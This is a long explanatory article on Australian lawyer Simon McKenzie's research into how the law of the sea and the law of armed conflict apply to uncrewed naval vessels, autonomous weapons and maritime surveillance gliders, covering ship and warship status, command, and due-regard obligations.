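# Simon McKenzie on state responsibility and the law of autonomous weapons

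## Simon McKenzie, the University of Queensland project and the law it studies

Simon McKenzie is an Australian international lawyer at Griffith Law School in Queensland. He studies how existing law applies to military machines with nobody on board or in direct control, such as uncrewed naval craft, surveillance drones and autonomous weapon systems. Autonomous weapon systems can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. McKenzie did much of this research at the University of Queensland, in a group called Law and the Future of War.

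Most of this work concerns rules that states wrote on the assumption that a person would be present, and it is often unclear what those rules require when nobody is. *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles* (McKenzie, 2020) gives an example from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which requires that it be possible to establish human control of a ship's steering immediately in areas of dense traffic. An uncrewed maritime vehicle (UMV), a craft on or under the sea, has nobody on board to take the wheel, and McKenzie thought it unclear whether an operator with a remote control would meet the requirement. Some safety rules of this sort do not strictly bind navies, though many states follow them as policy. Lawyers also disagree about how strictly to read treaties that assume people on board, as McKenzie noted in an abstract in ARDC's *ORCID Profile*, an Australian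 research-data service's list of his publications.

McKenzie starts from the premise that UMVs "will not be operating in a legal vacuum", as he wrote in the 2020 post. Two years later, in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, he, Liivoja and Massingham argued more generally that the law of armed conflict does not specifically ban autonomous functions in military systems, but that the general rules of international law still govern their use.

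Others think the general rules fall short. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international law governs human decisions and misses what happens when software chooses the target. The article describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. It also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to machines of this kind. These positions are compatible up to a point, since a rule can apply to a machine and still be very hard to satisfy or enforce. One has to work out rule by rule how well the law functions once the person is removed, and McKenzie's work mostly does this.

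### Career

McKenzie graduated in arts and law from the University of Tasmania in 2011 and began his career at a large commercial firm in Melbourne. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Simon McKenzie* profile, he then worked as a researcher at two courts. At the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave international crimes, he assisted the prosecutor's special adviser on the law of armed conflict. At the Supreme Court of Victoria, he studied how expert evidence was handled in the litigation over the Kilmore East bushfire, the largest class action in the state's history. He completed a doctorate in international criminal law at the University of Melbourne in 2018. Before moving to Queensland, he was a policy officer in the Victorian justice department, where his team worked on the criminal justice response to family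 violence.

His book, *Disputed Territories and International Criminal Law* (2020), is about Israeli settlements and the ICC, but his work on machines uses the same method of taking a rule made for one setting and trying it in another. The University of Queensland lists conference papers from the years before the book with titles such as "Old laws in new contexts" and "problems in translation". A notice for a public talk, Green Left's *UNAAQ Peace and Security Program public forum*, describes an interest in "doctrinal dilemmas that reveal the underlying structures or values of the legal regime".

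The Queensland fellowship had begun by October 2019, when McKenzie gave a seminar on autonomous naval vessels with Rob McLaughlin, a former legal officer in the Royal Australian Navy. According to the abstract on a University of Queensland events page, the sea is a good place to begin because legal terms such as "warship" have a long history, and applying them to a vessel without a crew may show how law and military technology affect each other more generally.

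The notice for a forum on 31 August 2024 lists McKenzie as a lecturer at Griffith Law School. Griffith University's *Griffith Law School Executives* page now lists him as Deputy Head of School (Learning and Teaching). It gives no start date, so he may have joined Griffith earlier than August 2024. His University of Queensland profile is out of date and still describes him as a research fellow, while the group's own staff page at Queensland lists him as an "Honorary Fellow".

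At Griffith he leads a project on decision support systems in targeting, software that helps armed forces identify lawful targets or assess whether an attack meets legal requirements. The project runs to the end of 2028, according to CivicGraph's *The laws of war and the use of decision support systems* (2026), a copy of the Australian Research Council's grant record. The subject differs slightly from the earlier work because a person still makes the decision but relies on a computer to do so.

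### The Queensland group and its funding

Rain Liivoja, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, leads Law and the Future of War. He came to Queensland from Melbourne in 2018 and has been a professor since 2023, according to The Conversation's *Rain Liivoja* page. According to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War* page, the group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in matters of security, focusing particularly on autonomous functions in military platforms, systems and weapons. Its members include Eve Massingham, Tim McFarland, Lauren Sanders and Damian Copeland.

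The group publishes mainly journal articles and book chapters, most with a short policy brief attached, on subjects ranging from autonomous vessels to radio spectrum and the medical enhancement of soldiers. McKenzie wrote or co-wrote seven of the papers in the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* list. He wrote three alone: one on whether a UMV is legally a ship, one on maritime surveillance, and one on how workplace safety law applies to the Australian Defence Force when it uses autonomous technology. Massingham co-wrote the other four, and Liivoja was also a co-author of the article about command. McKenzie's work on command and weapons is therefore joint, while he has mostly written alone on the law of the sea. In September 2020, McFarland wrote a short article with McKenzie, Massingham and Liivoja on whether the law already prohibits autonomous weapon systems. McFarland's own papers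 include one on the minimum human intervention an autonomous attack needs.

McKenzie and Sanders also edit and produce a podcast named after the group, *Law and the Future of War*, with guests from technology, law and the military. In the episode *The Law of Armed Conflict and New Technology*, McKenzie interviews Liivoja about the history of the law of armed conflict and the part pragmatism has played in it. In *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, Sanders asks Copeland, a serving member of the Australian Defence Force, about the legal checks states carry out on new weapons, and whether a single check is enough for a device that keeps learning. The Queensland law school published the podcast until July 2024, when the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security took it over.

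The Australian Government provided some of the group's funding through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. The centre helps industry develop what Liivoja, in the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, calls "useful gadgets" for Defence, from self-navigating vessels to weapons that work without a human pulling the trigger in real time. Liivoja says the group helps ensure that such systems comply with legal and ethical standards. The group also deals regularly with the Department of Defence, the Attorney-General's Department and the foreign ministry. Its members disclose the funding and add a disclaimer. On the Lowy Institute's *Eve Massingham* page, for example, Massingham states that the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the government or any other institution.

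A disclaimer cannot settle whether a funder's interests have influenced a conclusion. McKenzie's view that a UMV counts as a ship suits a navy that wants to buy UMVs. His 2023 article on surveillance vehicles suits it less, because he argues that a state may use force against such a vehicle if it enters the state's territory without permission. That rule would apply to Australia's vehicles as much as to any other state's. Since his conclusions do not all favour the navy, it seems fairer to judge each argument separately than to discount them all.

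### The law of the sea

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is the main treaty on the use of the ocean. It divides the sea into zones measured from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. A coastal state generally has more control over a foreign vessel the closer the vessel is to its shore.

Suppose a foreign naval craft sails from mid-ocean towards another country. It begins on the high seas, where no state is sovereign and all states have freedom of navigation. At 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from the coast, it enters the exclusive economic zone (EEZ). The coastal state is not sovereign there, but it controls natural resources, such as fish and seabed oil, and has jurisdiction over marine scientific research. Foreign vessels keep their freedom of navigation. Because these rights overlap, each state must have due regard to the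 other's rights, which means taking account of them when it exercises its own. UNCLOS does not define due regard further, which matters a good deal when the foreign vessel is a military surveillance craft.

At 12 nautical miles the craft reaches the territorial sea, where the coastal state is sovereign much as it is on land. Foreign ships still have a right of innocent passage. They may travel through without delay so long as they do nothing prejudicial to the coastal state's peace, good order or security, such as gathering intelligence against its defences. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. Internal waters, such as ports and many bays, lie landward of the baseline, and foreign ships generally need permission to enter them.

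The rules are more generous in straits used for international navigation, because shipping often has no other practical route. McKenzie gives the Strait of Malacca as an example in his 2024 article for The Conversation, *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons but no crew*. The sea lane there runs very close to the coasts of Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and a craft without navigational rights may have no firm legal basis for passing through. UNCLOS gives those rights to "ships" and "vessels" but defines neither word. Warships and other government craft on non-commercial service also have sovereign immunity, which protects them from seizure or enforcement by other states. A machine's classification can therefore affect both its navigational rights and its immunity.

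Negotiators drafted UNCLOS in the 1970s and early 1980s, well before uncrewed vessels were a realistic concern. McKenzie thinks an amendment would be the neatest solution but is unlikely, since 169 parties would have to agree. That leaves interpretation of the existing treaty and customary international law, the unwritten rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding. He advises Australia to state publicly what it thinks uncrewed vessels are allowed to do, because this can help form customary law.

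### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, and it binds them equally, whoever started the war. Most of the rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many of these rules also bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law.

The first is distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects, although civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack a radar station next to a block of flats if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what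 the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack that causes an unforeseeable disaster need not be a breach, and one that happens to harm no civilians may still have been unlawful. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so comparing them takes judgement.

The duty of precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. This wording assumes that people plan and decide on attacks. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that they still do when a weapon picks its own target. Military selection proceeds in stages, as planners narrow a pool of candidates by operational and legal criteria, and on this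 account even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not automate the whole process. If Sari is right, someone still has the duty to verify, though that person may have acted hours before the strike and without knowing exactly what the weapon would find.

Defenders also have duties, such as keeping military installations away from civilians where they can. In 2021, McKenzie and Massingham applied this duty to computer networks and found that military and civilian systems are hard to keep separate because they share some cables and the electromagnetic spectrum.

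### States and individuals

Suppose now that an attack on a market kills thirty civilians and breaks these rules. Two separate legal inquiries may follow.

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state must answer for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations if the conduct counts as its own, a requirement lawyers call attribution. Attribution is usually simple for armed forces because they are an organ of the state. A soldier's official acts are the state's acts, even when the soldier disobeys orders. No one has to prove that the government wanted the result, unless the rule at issue makes intention or knowledge part of the breach. A responsible state must stop the violation and make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

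The other inquiry concerns an individual's criminal liability. A criminal court has to identify an accused and establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for most crimes before the ICC includes proving intent and knowledge. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Many breaches of IHL are not war crimes, so a state may owe compensation for an attack even if nobody goes to prison for it. A conviction does not release the state from its own responsibility.

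The International Court of Justice, where South Africa has brought its case against Israel, hears disputes between states and can decide them only where the states have accepted its jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals. McKenzie's 2024 forum, which UNAA's *International Courts and Palestine* (2024) advertised, dealt with both courts in connection with Israel and Palestine.

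Autonomy makes the criminal inquiry harder. A post on the blog Rethinking SLIC describes a "liability gap" that widens as the nearest human becomes more remote from the weapon. It argues that an operator's power to intervene is of little use if the machine identifies and strikes a target faster than the operator can assess it. This argument is strongest where the law requires a guilty mind. It is much weaker as an excuse for a state whose armed forces chose to deploy the weapon, although a claimant would still have to show which obligation the state breached.

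A state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can also be responsible for that help. McKenzie and Massingham raised this in 2023 about AUKUS, the security arrangement under which Australia, Britain and the United States share submarine and other military technology. The more closely the three navies work together, the more often one of them may be helping with an operation that breaches another's obligations.

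## A navy vessel with no crew: ship, warship and command

In February 2024 the Australian government announced that its navy would acquire six "optionally crewed" vessels. McKenzie wrote about them the next day in The Conversation. He could see why a navy would want them, since a vessel without a crew can stay at sea longer, is stealthier and puts no sailors at risk. But it was unclear how such a vessel fits into the law of the sea, and he thought this uncertainty could make conflict more likely.

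Australia has since also been buying much smaller uncrewed craft. In March 2026 it announced a $176 million programme for the Bluebottle, a surface vessel made by Ocius Technology, and the company christened the first hull in June, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Ocius Bluebottle hull christened* (2026). By November the navy was preparing Bluebottles to hunt submarines, according to Arthur's *Australia preps Bluebottle USV for submarine-hunting role* (2026). The progress of this separate programme does not indicate when the six armed vessels will enter service.

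With sailors on board, one of the six would be a warship like any other. The legal difficulty begins when they get off.

### Is it a ship?

UNCLOS defines neither "ship" nor "vessel", so whether a craft with no crew counts as one depends on interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and takes account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. The drafting history can confirm the result or help where doubt remains.

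In *When Is a Ship a Ship?* (2020), McKenzie asked whether a vessel needs people on board to be a "ship" or a "warship". In the research-paper version, he concludes that "ship" is broad enough to include both remotely controlled and autonomous UMVs. The word's ordinary meaning poses little obstacle to this reading. *From technology to law*, an article on armed sea drones, supports him, noting that neither dictionaries nor the maritime conventions make a crew part of the definition of a ship. It reaches a very different conclusion about warships.

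McKenzie argues from the purpose of UNCLOS that "ship" should be defined broadly, because states designed the treaty as a constitution for the ocean, with a very broad scope. UNCLOS also gives ships duties as well as rights, so a narrow definition would have the odd result of freeing excluded craft from many of those duties.

McKenzie also uses the case as an example of when lawyers should prefer an "evolutionary" interpretation, in which a general word can come to cover things its drafters never imagined. International courts sometimes read treaties this way, as when the International Court of Justice held in 2009 that a right to navigate for purposes of "commerce", in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, extended to carrying tourists.

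The state whose flag a vessel flies also has a say in whether it is a ship. Article 91 of UNCLOS leaves each state to set the conditions on which it grants its nationality to ships. In *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy argue that the flag state's national law decides whether a craft is a ship at all. If they are right, Australia could largely settle the status of its vessels by registering them. But registering a torpedo would hardly give it the right of innocent passage, so there must be some limit to this power.

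Article 94, the main textual obstacle, obliges flag states to regulate the crewing of their ships and to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a suitably qualified crew of appropriate size. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, reads this as requiring ships to have crews, which would make it hard to classify maritime drones as ships.

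The objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 94 concerns what a flag state must do about its ships, and a ship that breaks the crewing rules is still a ship. An oil tanker abandoned by its crew is still an oil tanker. The wording also leaves some room for uncrewed ships, since the appropriate number of people for a vessel designed to sail empty may be zero, and a qualified master might be in charge from shore. Petrig makes a broader point in *Unmanned Vessels and the UNCLOS* that is harder to answer. She argues that UNCLOS assumes throughout that there are people on board, so their absence has serious repercussions. Article 98, for instance, requires states to make shipmasters help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea. An uncrewed vessel could report a man in the water but might have no means of pulling him out. This is a good reason to worry about how UMVs will perform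 a ship's duties, but it does not show that they are not ships.

McKenzie's reading is more convincing for some craft than for others. Sea Hunter, an American vessel built to track submarines, is 40 metres long and can reach 27 knots, and in 2019 it sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew. It would be strange not to call it a ship. The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* contrasts it with the Wave Glider, which is just over three metres long and travels at 1.3 knots. Underwater gliders are even harder to classify as ships. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* describes small, torpedo-shaped devices that rise and sink by changing their ballast and that currents can push off course. Australia's six vessels are much more like Sea Hunter.

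### Is it a warship?

UNCLOS defines "warship" but not "ship". Under Article 29, a warship must be a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears the external marks of its nationality. It must be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A navy can easily own an uncrewed vessel and mark it correctly. Command is more difficult, and McKenzie has written about it separately. The biggest problem is the crew. McKenzie concedes that, on a plain reading, a vessel with nobody on board cannot be a warship. *From technology to law* adopts that reading and treats the physical presence of a crew as the decisive difference between a warship and other craft, so naval personnel who steer a drone from shore do not count as its crew.

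The alternative reading relies on the history of the definition. For centuries states had licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy trade for profit. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished the practice, and states then needed a way to tell a warship from an armed private vessel. Hague Convention VII of 1907, on converting merchant ships into warships, required state authority, distinguishing marks, a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas turned these conditions into a general definition of a warship, which UNCLOS adopted with small changes. McKenzie infers that the aim was to keep legally authorised violence under state control, not to reserve the right to fight for vessels with people on board. A disciplined naval crew operating the vessel from land would serve that aim just as well.

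McKenzie is less firm on what counts as a warship than on what counts as a ship. In 2020 he wrote only that the definition of a warship would be harder for UMVs to meet, and that it was unclear whether an autonomous one could meet it. By 2024 he clearly favoured reading Article 29 according to its purpose, but he still called the matter a dilemma and looked to states to resolve it.

The text of Article 29 may support McKenzie's case more than he allows. *From technology to law* treats physical presence as an explicit requirement, but the words "on board" do not appear in Article 29. The paper also accepts that an officer can command a vessel from elsewhere, because no ordinary definition of command requires the officer to be aboard. It is fair to reply that "manning" a ship has always meant putting people on it, but the case for physical presence is then an inference from usage, much as McKenzie's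 case is an inference from history.

Even a purposive reading requires a crew under military discipline, so a vessel that private contractors operate from shore would not be a warship on either reading. An autonomous vessel is harder to fit within the definition because there may be nobody steering it. Its crew would have to be the people who program, launch and supervise it, which stretches the word a good deal further than remote control does.

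Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion article about the South China Sea, raises the practical worry that the generous reading could make it too easy to convert ships into warships. If a crew can be ashore, a government might install a control link on a merchant ship, assign it an officer and some sailors in an office, and claim it as a warship. States were already trying to regulate the conversion of merchant ships in 1907. Requiring external marks would help somewhat, but other ships would find it harder to know what they were looking at.

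### What states and experts have accepted

Later practice could settle the argument, and *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, from the American maritime security forum CIMSEC, relies on such practice. It argues that manning should not mean only being physically aboard, and cites the International Maritime Organization's work on autonomous ships as evidence that states are coming to accept uncrewed vessels. That work concerns commercial shipping, so it helps show that an uncrewed vessel can be a "ship" but gives hardly any support for calling one a "warship".

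The United States has the clearest position on warships. Its naval handbook on the law of operations provides that neither the commanding officer nor the crew need be on board. The 2025 Newport Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, goes further and accepts that warships may be autonomous. In evidence to the House of Lords in November 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence similarly thought that an evolutionary reading of the convention could allow an uncrewed vessel to be a warship, which would help keep the state accountable for what the vessel does (Marine Technology News, 2025).

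American practice is limited evidence of what UNCLOS means. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that the United States is not a party to the treaty, although it treats much of it as customary law. The Vienna Convention gives weight to practice that shows agreement among the parties. A handbook from a non-party can help form custom, but it cannot show that the 169 parties agree.

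Other countries have said less. In its naval classification manual, Australia calls remote and autonomous systems "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. Seven months after the government announced the six vessels, Australian military lawyers at a workshop in Manila were still discussing whether an officer must be aboard to command and whether a crew must be physically present (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Ukraine has used its MAGURA sea drones to sink several Russian warships and shoot down a helicopter and a fighter jet. It usually calls them drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has classified them as warships or even registered them as ships.

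Scholars still disagree about method as much as about result. Puspitawati, Susanto and colleagues (2026), in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles and the Normative Gaps of UNCLOS 1982*, apply a functional and evolutionary interpretation to underwater craft, much as McKenzie did to UMVs in general. *From technology to law* regards the expansive view as a policy choice that suits powerful navies, and urges other states to declare their positions before that view prevails by default. McKenzie gives Australia much the same advice, though he favours a result that accommodates uncrewed vessels.

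### What depends on the answer

The two labels carry different rights. The table assumes that the vessel is on non-commercial government service.

| Status | Passage through territorial seas and straits | Sovereign immunity | Position in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes | May attack, enforce a blockade, and stop and search merchant ships |
| Government ship that is not a warship | Yes | Yes | No right to take part in hostilities |
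| Weapon that is not a ship | No | Not by virtue of its classification | The state may use it as it would a mine or torpedo |

In peacetime, then, Australia gets most of what it needs if its vessels count as ships. They could pass through the Strait of Malacca and would have immunity whether or not they were also warships. The label "warship" matters most in war, and the navy clearly has wartime uses in mind. In its 2020 strategy, it anticipated UMVs that would lay mines and strike targets on land by 2040.

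*From technology to law* would place uncrewed armed craft in the bottom row. They would then lack navigational rights, and states would have to review them as new weapons before using them. This part of the argument is difficult to follow, because the article accepts that a sea drone can be a ship, and Article 17 of UNCLOS gives innocent passage to ships of all states, whether or not they are warships. A drone that fails the warship test should therefore lose its right to fight but keep its right of passage.

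The comparison with weapons works well for a small boat packed with explosives that is meant to blow up when it hits its target, but much less well for a large vessel that carries missiles and returns to port afterwards. The Newport Manual also treats explosive boats as weapons, even though it accepts autonomous warships. *From technology to law* proposes, by analogy with the 1907 rules on drifting mines, that an uncrewed drone should make itself harmless within an hour of its operator losing control. That rule is sensible for an explosive boat, but an enemy could use it to disarm one of Australia's six vessels by jamming its communications for an hour.

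Disagreement over a vessel's status could also be dangerous before any war starts. McKenzie finds it easier to imagine the United States sending an uncrewed fleet close to the Chinese coast to assert freedom of navigation than risking a crewed one. An attack on a warship may amount to an "armed attack", which under the United Nations Charter entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. Destroying a weapon would not in itself create that right, though it might still be unlawful. If China sank a vessel that it considered a weapon and the United States considered a warship, the two governments would disagree about whether the United States could lawfully respond with force.

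### Can an officer command a machine?

Two years before he wrote about the six vessels, McKenzie examined the command requirement with Liivoja and Massingham. The requirement also applies to military aircraft. The 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, which never became a treaty but which lawyers treat as evidence of customary law, require a member of the armed forces to command a military aircraft. That person can be enlisted, whereas a warship's commander must be a commissioned officer.

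The three had explained the purpose of the requirement in an earlier post, *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (2020). Command combines the authority to give orders with responsibility for the orders given and those not given. Warships and military aircraft may do things in war that would otherwise be unlawful, and states must not outsource those rights, so the attacking craft must be linked to somebody in the military hierarchy. Similarly, members of an irregular armed group qualify for prisoner-of-war status only if, among other things, they have a commander who is responsible for them.

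Massingham and colleagues thought remote control posed no great difficulty, because the operator directs what the craft does. A craft that only follows a program written by military personnel is arguably similar, since their instructions limit its behaviour. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark already include preprogrammed or automated systems in their definitions of military aircraft, although their doctrine does not explain how far this can go. For a system that learns from its surroundings, the 2020 post left open whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning. It warned that at some level of autonomy a craft would no longer be under command and would cease to be a warship.

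The 2022 article applied the Vienna Convention's steps for interpreting treaties to find where that point lies. The ordinary meaning of "under the command" did not settle the matter, because armed forces understand the phrase in various ways, and neither the context nor the purpose of the treaties was conclusive. The drafting history and later state practice supported the view that a commander need not directly oversee every decision. On this view, the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

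An officer might, for example, order an uncrewed vessel to patrol an area and follow any submarine it detects. The vessel then chooses its own course and decides which sonar contact to pursue. On this test it remains under command, like a junior officer who is given an objective and works out how to achieve it. If it leaves the area to chase a fishing boat it has mistaken for a submarine, it is no longer doing what the officer intended.

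This also answers an objection in *From technology to law*, which concludes that a fully autonomous vessel must fail the command condition because an AI cannot hold an officer's commission. That would follow only if the software had to be the commander. Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie take the commander to be the officer who sends the vessel out. Under Australian military doctrine, too, command is a human function that machines cannot perform.

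The intent test has a weakness, however, because a vessel can do what its commander wanted by luck. An officer who has lost contact with it may not find out until later whether it did. Senior commanders are nearly always far from the units they command, as the 2020 post observes, but an admiral's ships have captains who can notice that something has gone wrong and who answer for what they do next. An uncrewed vessel has nobody in that position. For command to be meaningful, the officer would need good evidence beforehand of how the vessel behaves, and probably a way to recall it. The commentary to an expert manual on air warfare, which the post cites, similarly says that a party to a conflict ought to maintain a system that can gather and assess information and direct its units accordingly.

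Even if an officer commands the vessel, Article 29 still requires a crew. The 2022 article removes the command obstacle to treating an autonomous vessel as a warship, but not the crew requirement, which is harder to overcome.

### Using the right of passage

McKenzie's more recent work on navigation focuses less on what a UMV is than on what it must be able to do. In *The Future of Ocean Technology and Navigational Rights* (2025), he argues that autonomous craft will be able to exercise navigational rights through the territorial sea without real difficulty, because UNCLOS uses such broad terms. He is more confident here than in his earlier statements about autonomous vessels, though this argument concerns passage and not the right to fight.

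Most of his conditions concern design. An underwater vehicle must be able to travel on the surface. A UMV must also be able to switch off some of its sensors and information-collection systems, because a ship in innocent passage may not gather intelligence against the coastal state. This may be awkward for an autonomous vessel, which needs some sensors to avoid collisions, and a foreign coastguard cannot easily tell from a distance which ones are running.

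McKenzie is most concerned with communication. Coastal states have a legitimate interest in being able to contact vessels passing through their waters, or at least in knowing which person or organisation to approach with a question or complaint. Article 30 of UNCLOS gives that interest some force by allowing a coastal state to require a foreign warship to leave its territorial sea immediately if the ship breaks the state's rules on passage and disregards a request to comply. An officer can radio this request to a crewed ship. If nobody on board or ashore is listening, the coastal state cannot make the request and may have to decide what to do about the vessel without knowing whether anyone is in charge.

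## An uncrewed surveillance vehicle off another state's coast

A Wave Glider is a surfboard-sized float with a set of fins hanging several metres below it on a cable. The fins turn the motion of the waves into slow forward movement, and solar panels power the instruments, so it can stay at sea for months. In *Autonomous Technology and Dynamic Obligations* (2021), McKenzie imagines a navy sending a fleet of small craft like this into another state's EEZ, where they stay and gather military data. They might listen for submarines or record which ships come and go.

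The law is clearer in the territorial sea, where innocent passage rules out gathering intelligence. In the EEZ, states have argued for decades about whether foreign military surveillance is lawful. The argument has mostly concerned crewed ships and aircraft, which are expensive and fairly few, and McKenzie expects UMVs to increase the scale of surveillance. His example does not need advanced technology. Citing a 2019 study by RAND, an American research organisation, he thought that a UMV able to spy inside foreign territory and cope with whatever it met there was many years away. A glider that floats offshore and listens needs very little judgement to operate, though it may need more to comply with the law.

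### Research or surveillance?

Part XIII of UNCLOS requires a foreign state to obtain the coastal state's consent for marine scientific research in the EEZ. If the gliders are doing research, the navy must ask for consent, which would largely defeat the mission's purpose. UNCLOS does not define marine scientific research, apparently because the drafters thought Part XIII as a whole made the meaning clear enough.

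McKenzie argues that the purpose of collecting data determines whether it counts as research or military surveillance, even if the instruments and readings are identical. Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels through water, so a climate scientist and a submarine hunter may want the same figures. If a navy collects them to find submarines, that is military surveillance, and the consent rule does not apply. Other parts of UNCLOS support this kind of distinction, since the articles on innocent passage and straits refer to research and surveys separately, whereas Part XIII covers only research.

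Zhang Haiwen, a Chinese scholar whom McKenzie cites, is among those who would give coastal states control over military surveys too. There is a good practical argument for this, because a coastal state can see a glider but not its purpose, and a research institute can pass its data to a navy. A test based on the type of data would be easier to apply, but it would cover much ordinary naval activity, since warships routinely measure water temperature to make their sonar work. McKenzie seems right to treat military surveys as a separate category. He also recognises that the law here depends on working out what a vessel's operator intends, which he counts among the features of the law that will be hard for autonomous craft to handle.

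### The freedoms in Article 58

An activity is not automatically open to the navy just because it is not research. Article 58 gives all states the freedoms of navigation, overflight, and laying submarine cables and pipelines in the EEZ, along with "other internationally lawful uses of the sea" related to these. It does not list surveillance, but McKenzie considers surveillance one of the other lawful uses.

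In a 2009 chapter on surveillance aircraft, the international lawyer Kaiyan Kaikobad read the freedoms more narrowly, arguing that they do not extend to military surveillance without the coastal state's consent. His reading has some appeal, since circling an area to record what is below is arguably different from flying across it. McKenzie keeps to the wider reading, and the wording of Article 58 supports him because it covers uses related to movement as well as movement itself. The negotiators could also have prohibited intelligence gathering in the EEZ, as they did for innocent passage, but they included no such rule.

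Even if Kaikobad is right, surveillance would not automatically be unlawful. Article 59 covers conflicts over uses of the EEZ that UNCLOS assigns neither to the coastal state nor to anyone else. They should be resolved based on equity and all the relevant circumstances, including how important the interests involved are to each side and to the international community. A coastal state could then ask a tribunal to weigh its security against the other state's interest in surveillance, which it has much less scope to do under Article 58.

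### Whose interests count

A state that uses its Article 58 freedoms must have due regard to the "rights and duties" of the coastal state. Article 56 lists these, and security is not among them. The list covers natural resources and other economic uses of the zone, such as producing energy from wind and currents, as well as artificial islands, marine scientific research and the protection of the marine environment.

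McKenzie concludes that the navy must take account of the coastal state's economic and environmental interests, such as fishing grounds and reefs, but not its security interests, such as keeping its submarines hidden. This is an odd result, because the threat to its security is probably what bothers the coastal state most about the gliders.

China disagrees and maintains that foreign military surveillance in its EEZ requires its permission. Besides the argument about research, Chinese lawyers point out that UNCLOS reserves the sea for peaceful purposes, and they doubt that collecting data that would help in an attack on the coastal state is peaceful. In their view, due regard should extend to security. Other states sympathise with parts of this position. Brazil declared when it joined UNCLOS that the treaty does not authorise foreign military exercises in the EEZ without consent, particularly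 those with weapons or explosives, and India, Malaysia and Thailand have made similar declarations. These declarations are mainly about exercises, however, and a state could object to gunfire in its fishing grounds without objecting to acoustic surveillance.

The United States holds that military activities, including surveillance, remain lawful everywhere beyond the territorial sea. It argues that states created the EEZ to give coastal states control of resources, and that some coastal states also wanted security powers there but did not get them. It reads "peaceful purposes" as ruling out aggression but not ordinary naval operations, because otherwise no warship could sail through an EEZ.

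McKenzie's reading is much closer to the American one, and China's own conduct gives it some support. McKenzie cites reports of Chinese naval surveillance off Australia in 2017 and near Papua New Guinea in 2019, and of a dozen Chinese underwater drones in the Indian Ocean in 2020. China could reply that it is only doing what those coastal states allow, but then each state would decide what others may do in its EEZ, and EEZs were supposed to have one set of rules.

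### Why due regard is a dynamic obligation

The leading decision on due regard concerns a marine protected area, not spying. Britain declared the area in 2010 around the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, which it administered and Mauritius claimed. Britain had earlier promised Mauritius fishing rights there and the eventual return of the islands. Mauritius brought a case under UNCLOS, and in 2015 the arbitral tribunal held that Britain had not given due regard to Mauritius's rights.

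The tribunal declined to find "any universal rule of conduct" in the phrase. A state need not avoid every impairment of another's rights, but it may not simply note those rights and carry on. How much regard it must show depends on the nature and importance of the rights, how far the activity would impair them, the nature and importance of the activity, and whether there is an alternative. The state will usually have to consult the rights holder. The tribunal contrasted Britain's treatment of Mauritius with its treatment of the United States, which has a military base on the island of Diego Garcia. Britain had discussed American concerns, suggested compromises and offered assurances, but it had done little of this for Mauritius.

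McKenzie calls obligations of this kind "dynamic". Suppose a navy wants to hold a live-fire exercise in a foreign EEZ. Fishing boats will have to leave the area, perhaps for days, and explosions may kill fish. The navy should at least warn the coastal state and probably consult it, and it may have to move the exercise if there is an equally good site away from the fishing grounds. A few gliders in the same place would interfere with almost nothing, so due regard may require little more than keeping them away from nets.

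The answer changes again if the navy sends three hundred gliders, or puts them on a busy fishing ground at the height of the season. Nets will catch some of them, and others will fail and leave batteries and plastic in the water. UNCLOS exempts naval craft from its detailed environmental rules, but Article 236 still requires states to ensure that these craft comply as far as is reasonable and practicable. A programmer cannot reduce this to a minimum distance or a maximum number of gliders, because the right figure depends on where the gliders are and what other people are doing there. The duty to take precautions in attack also depends on the circumstances.

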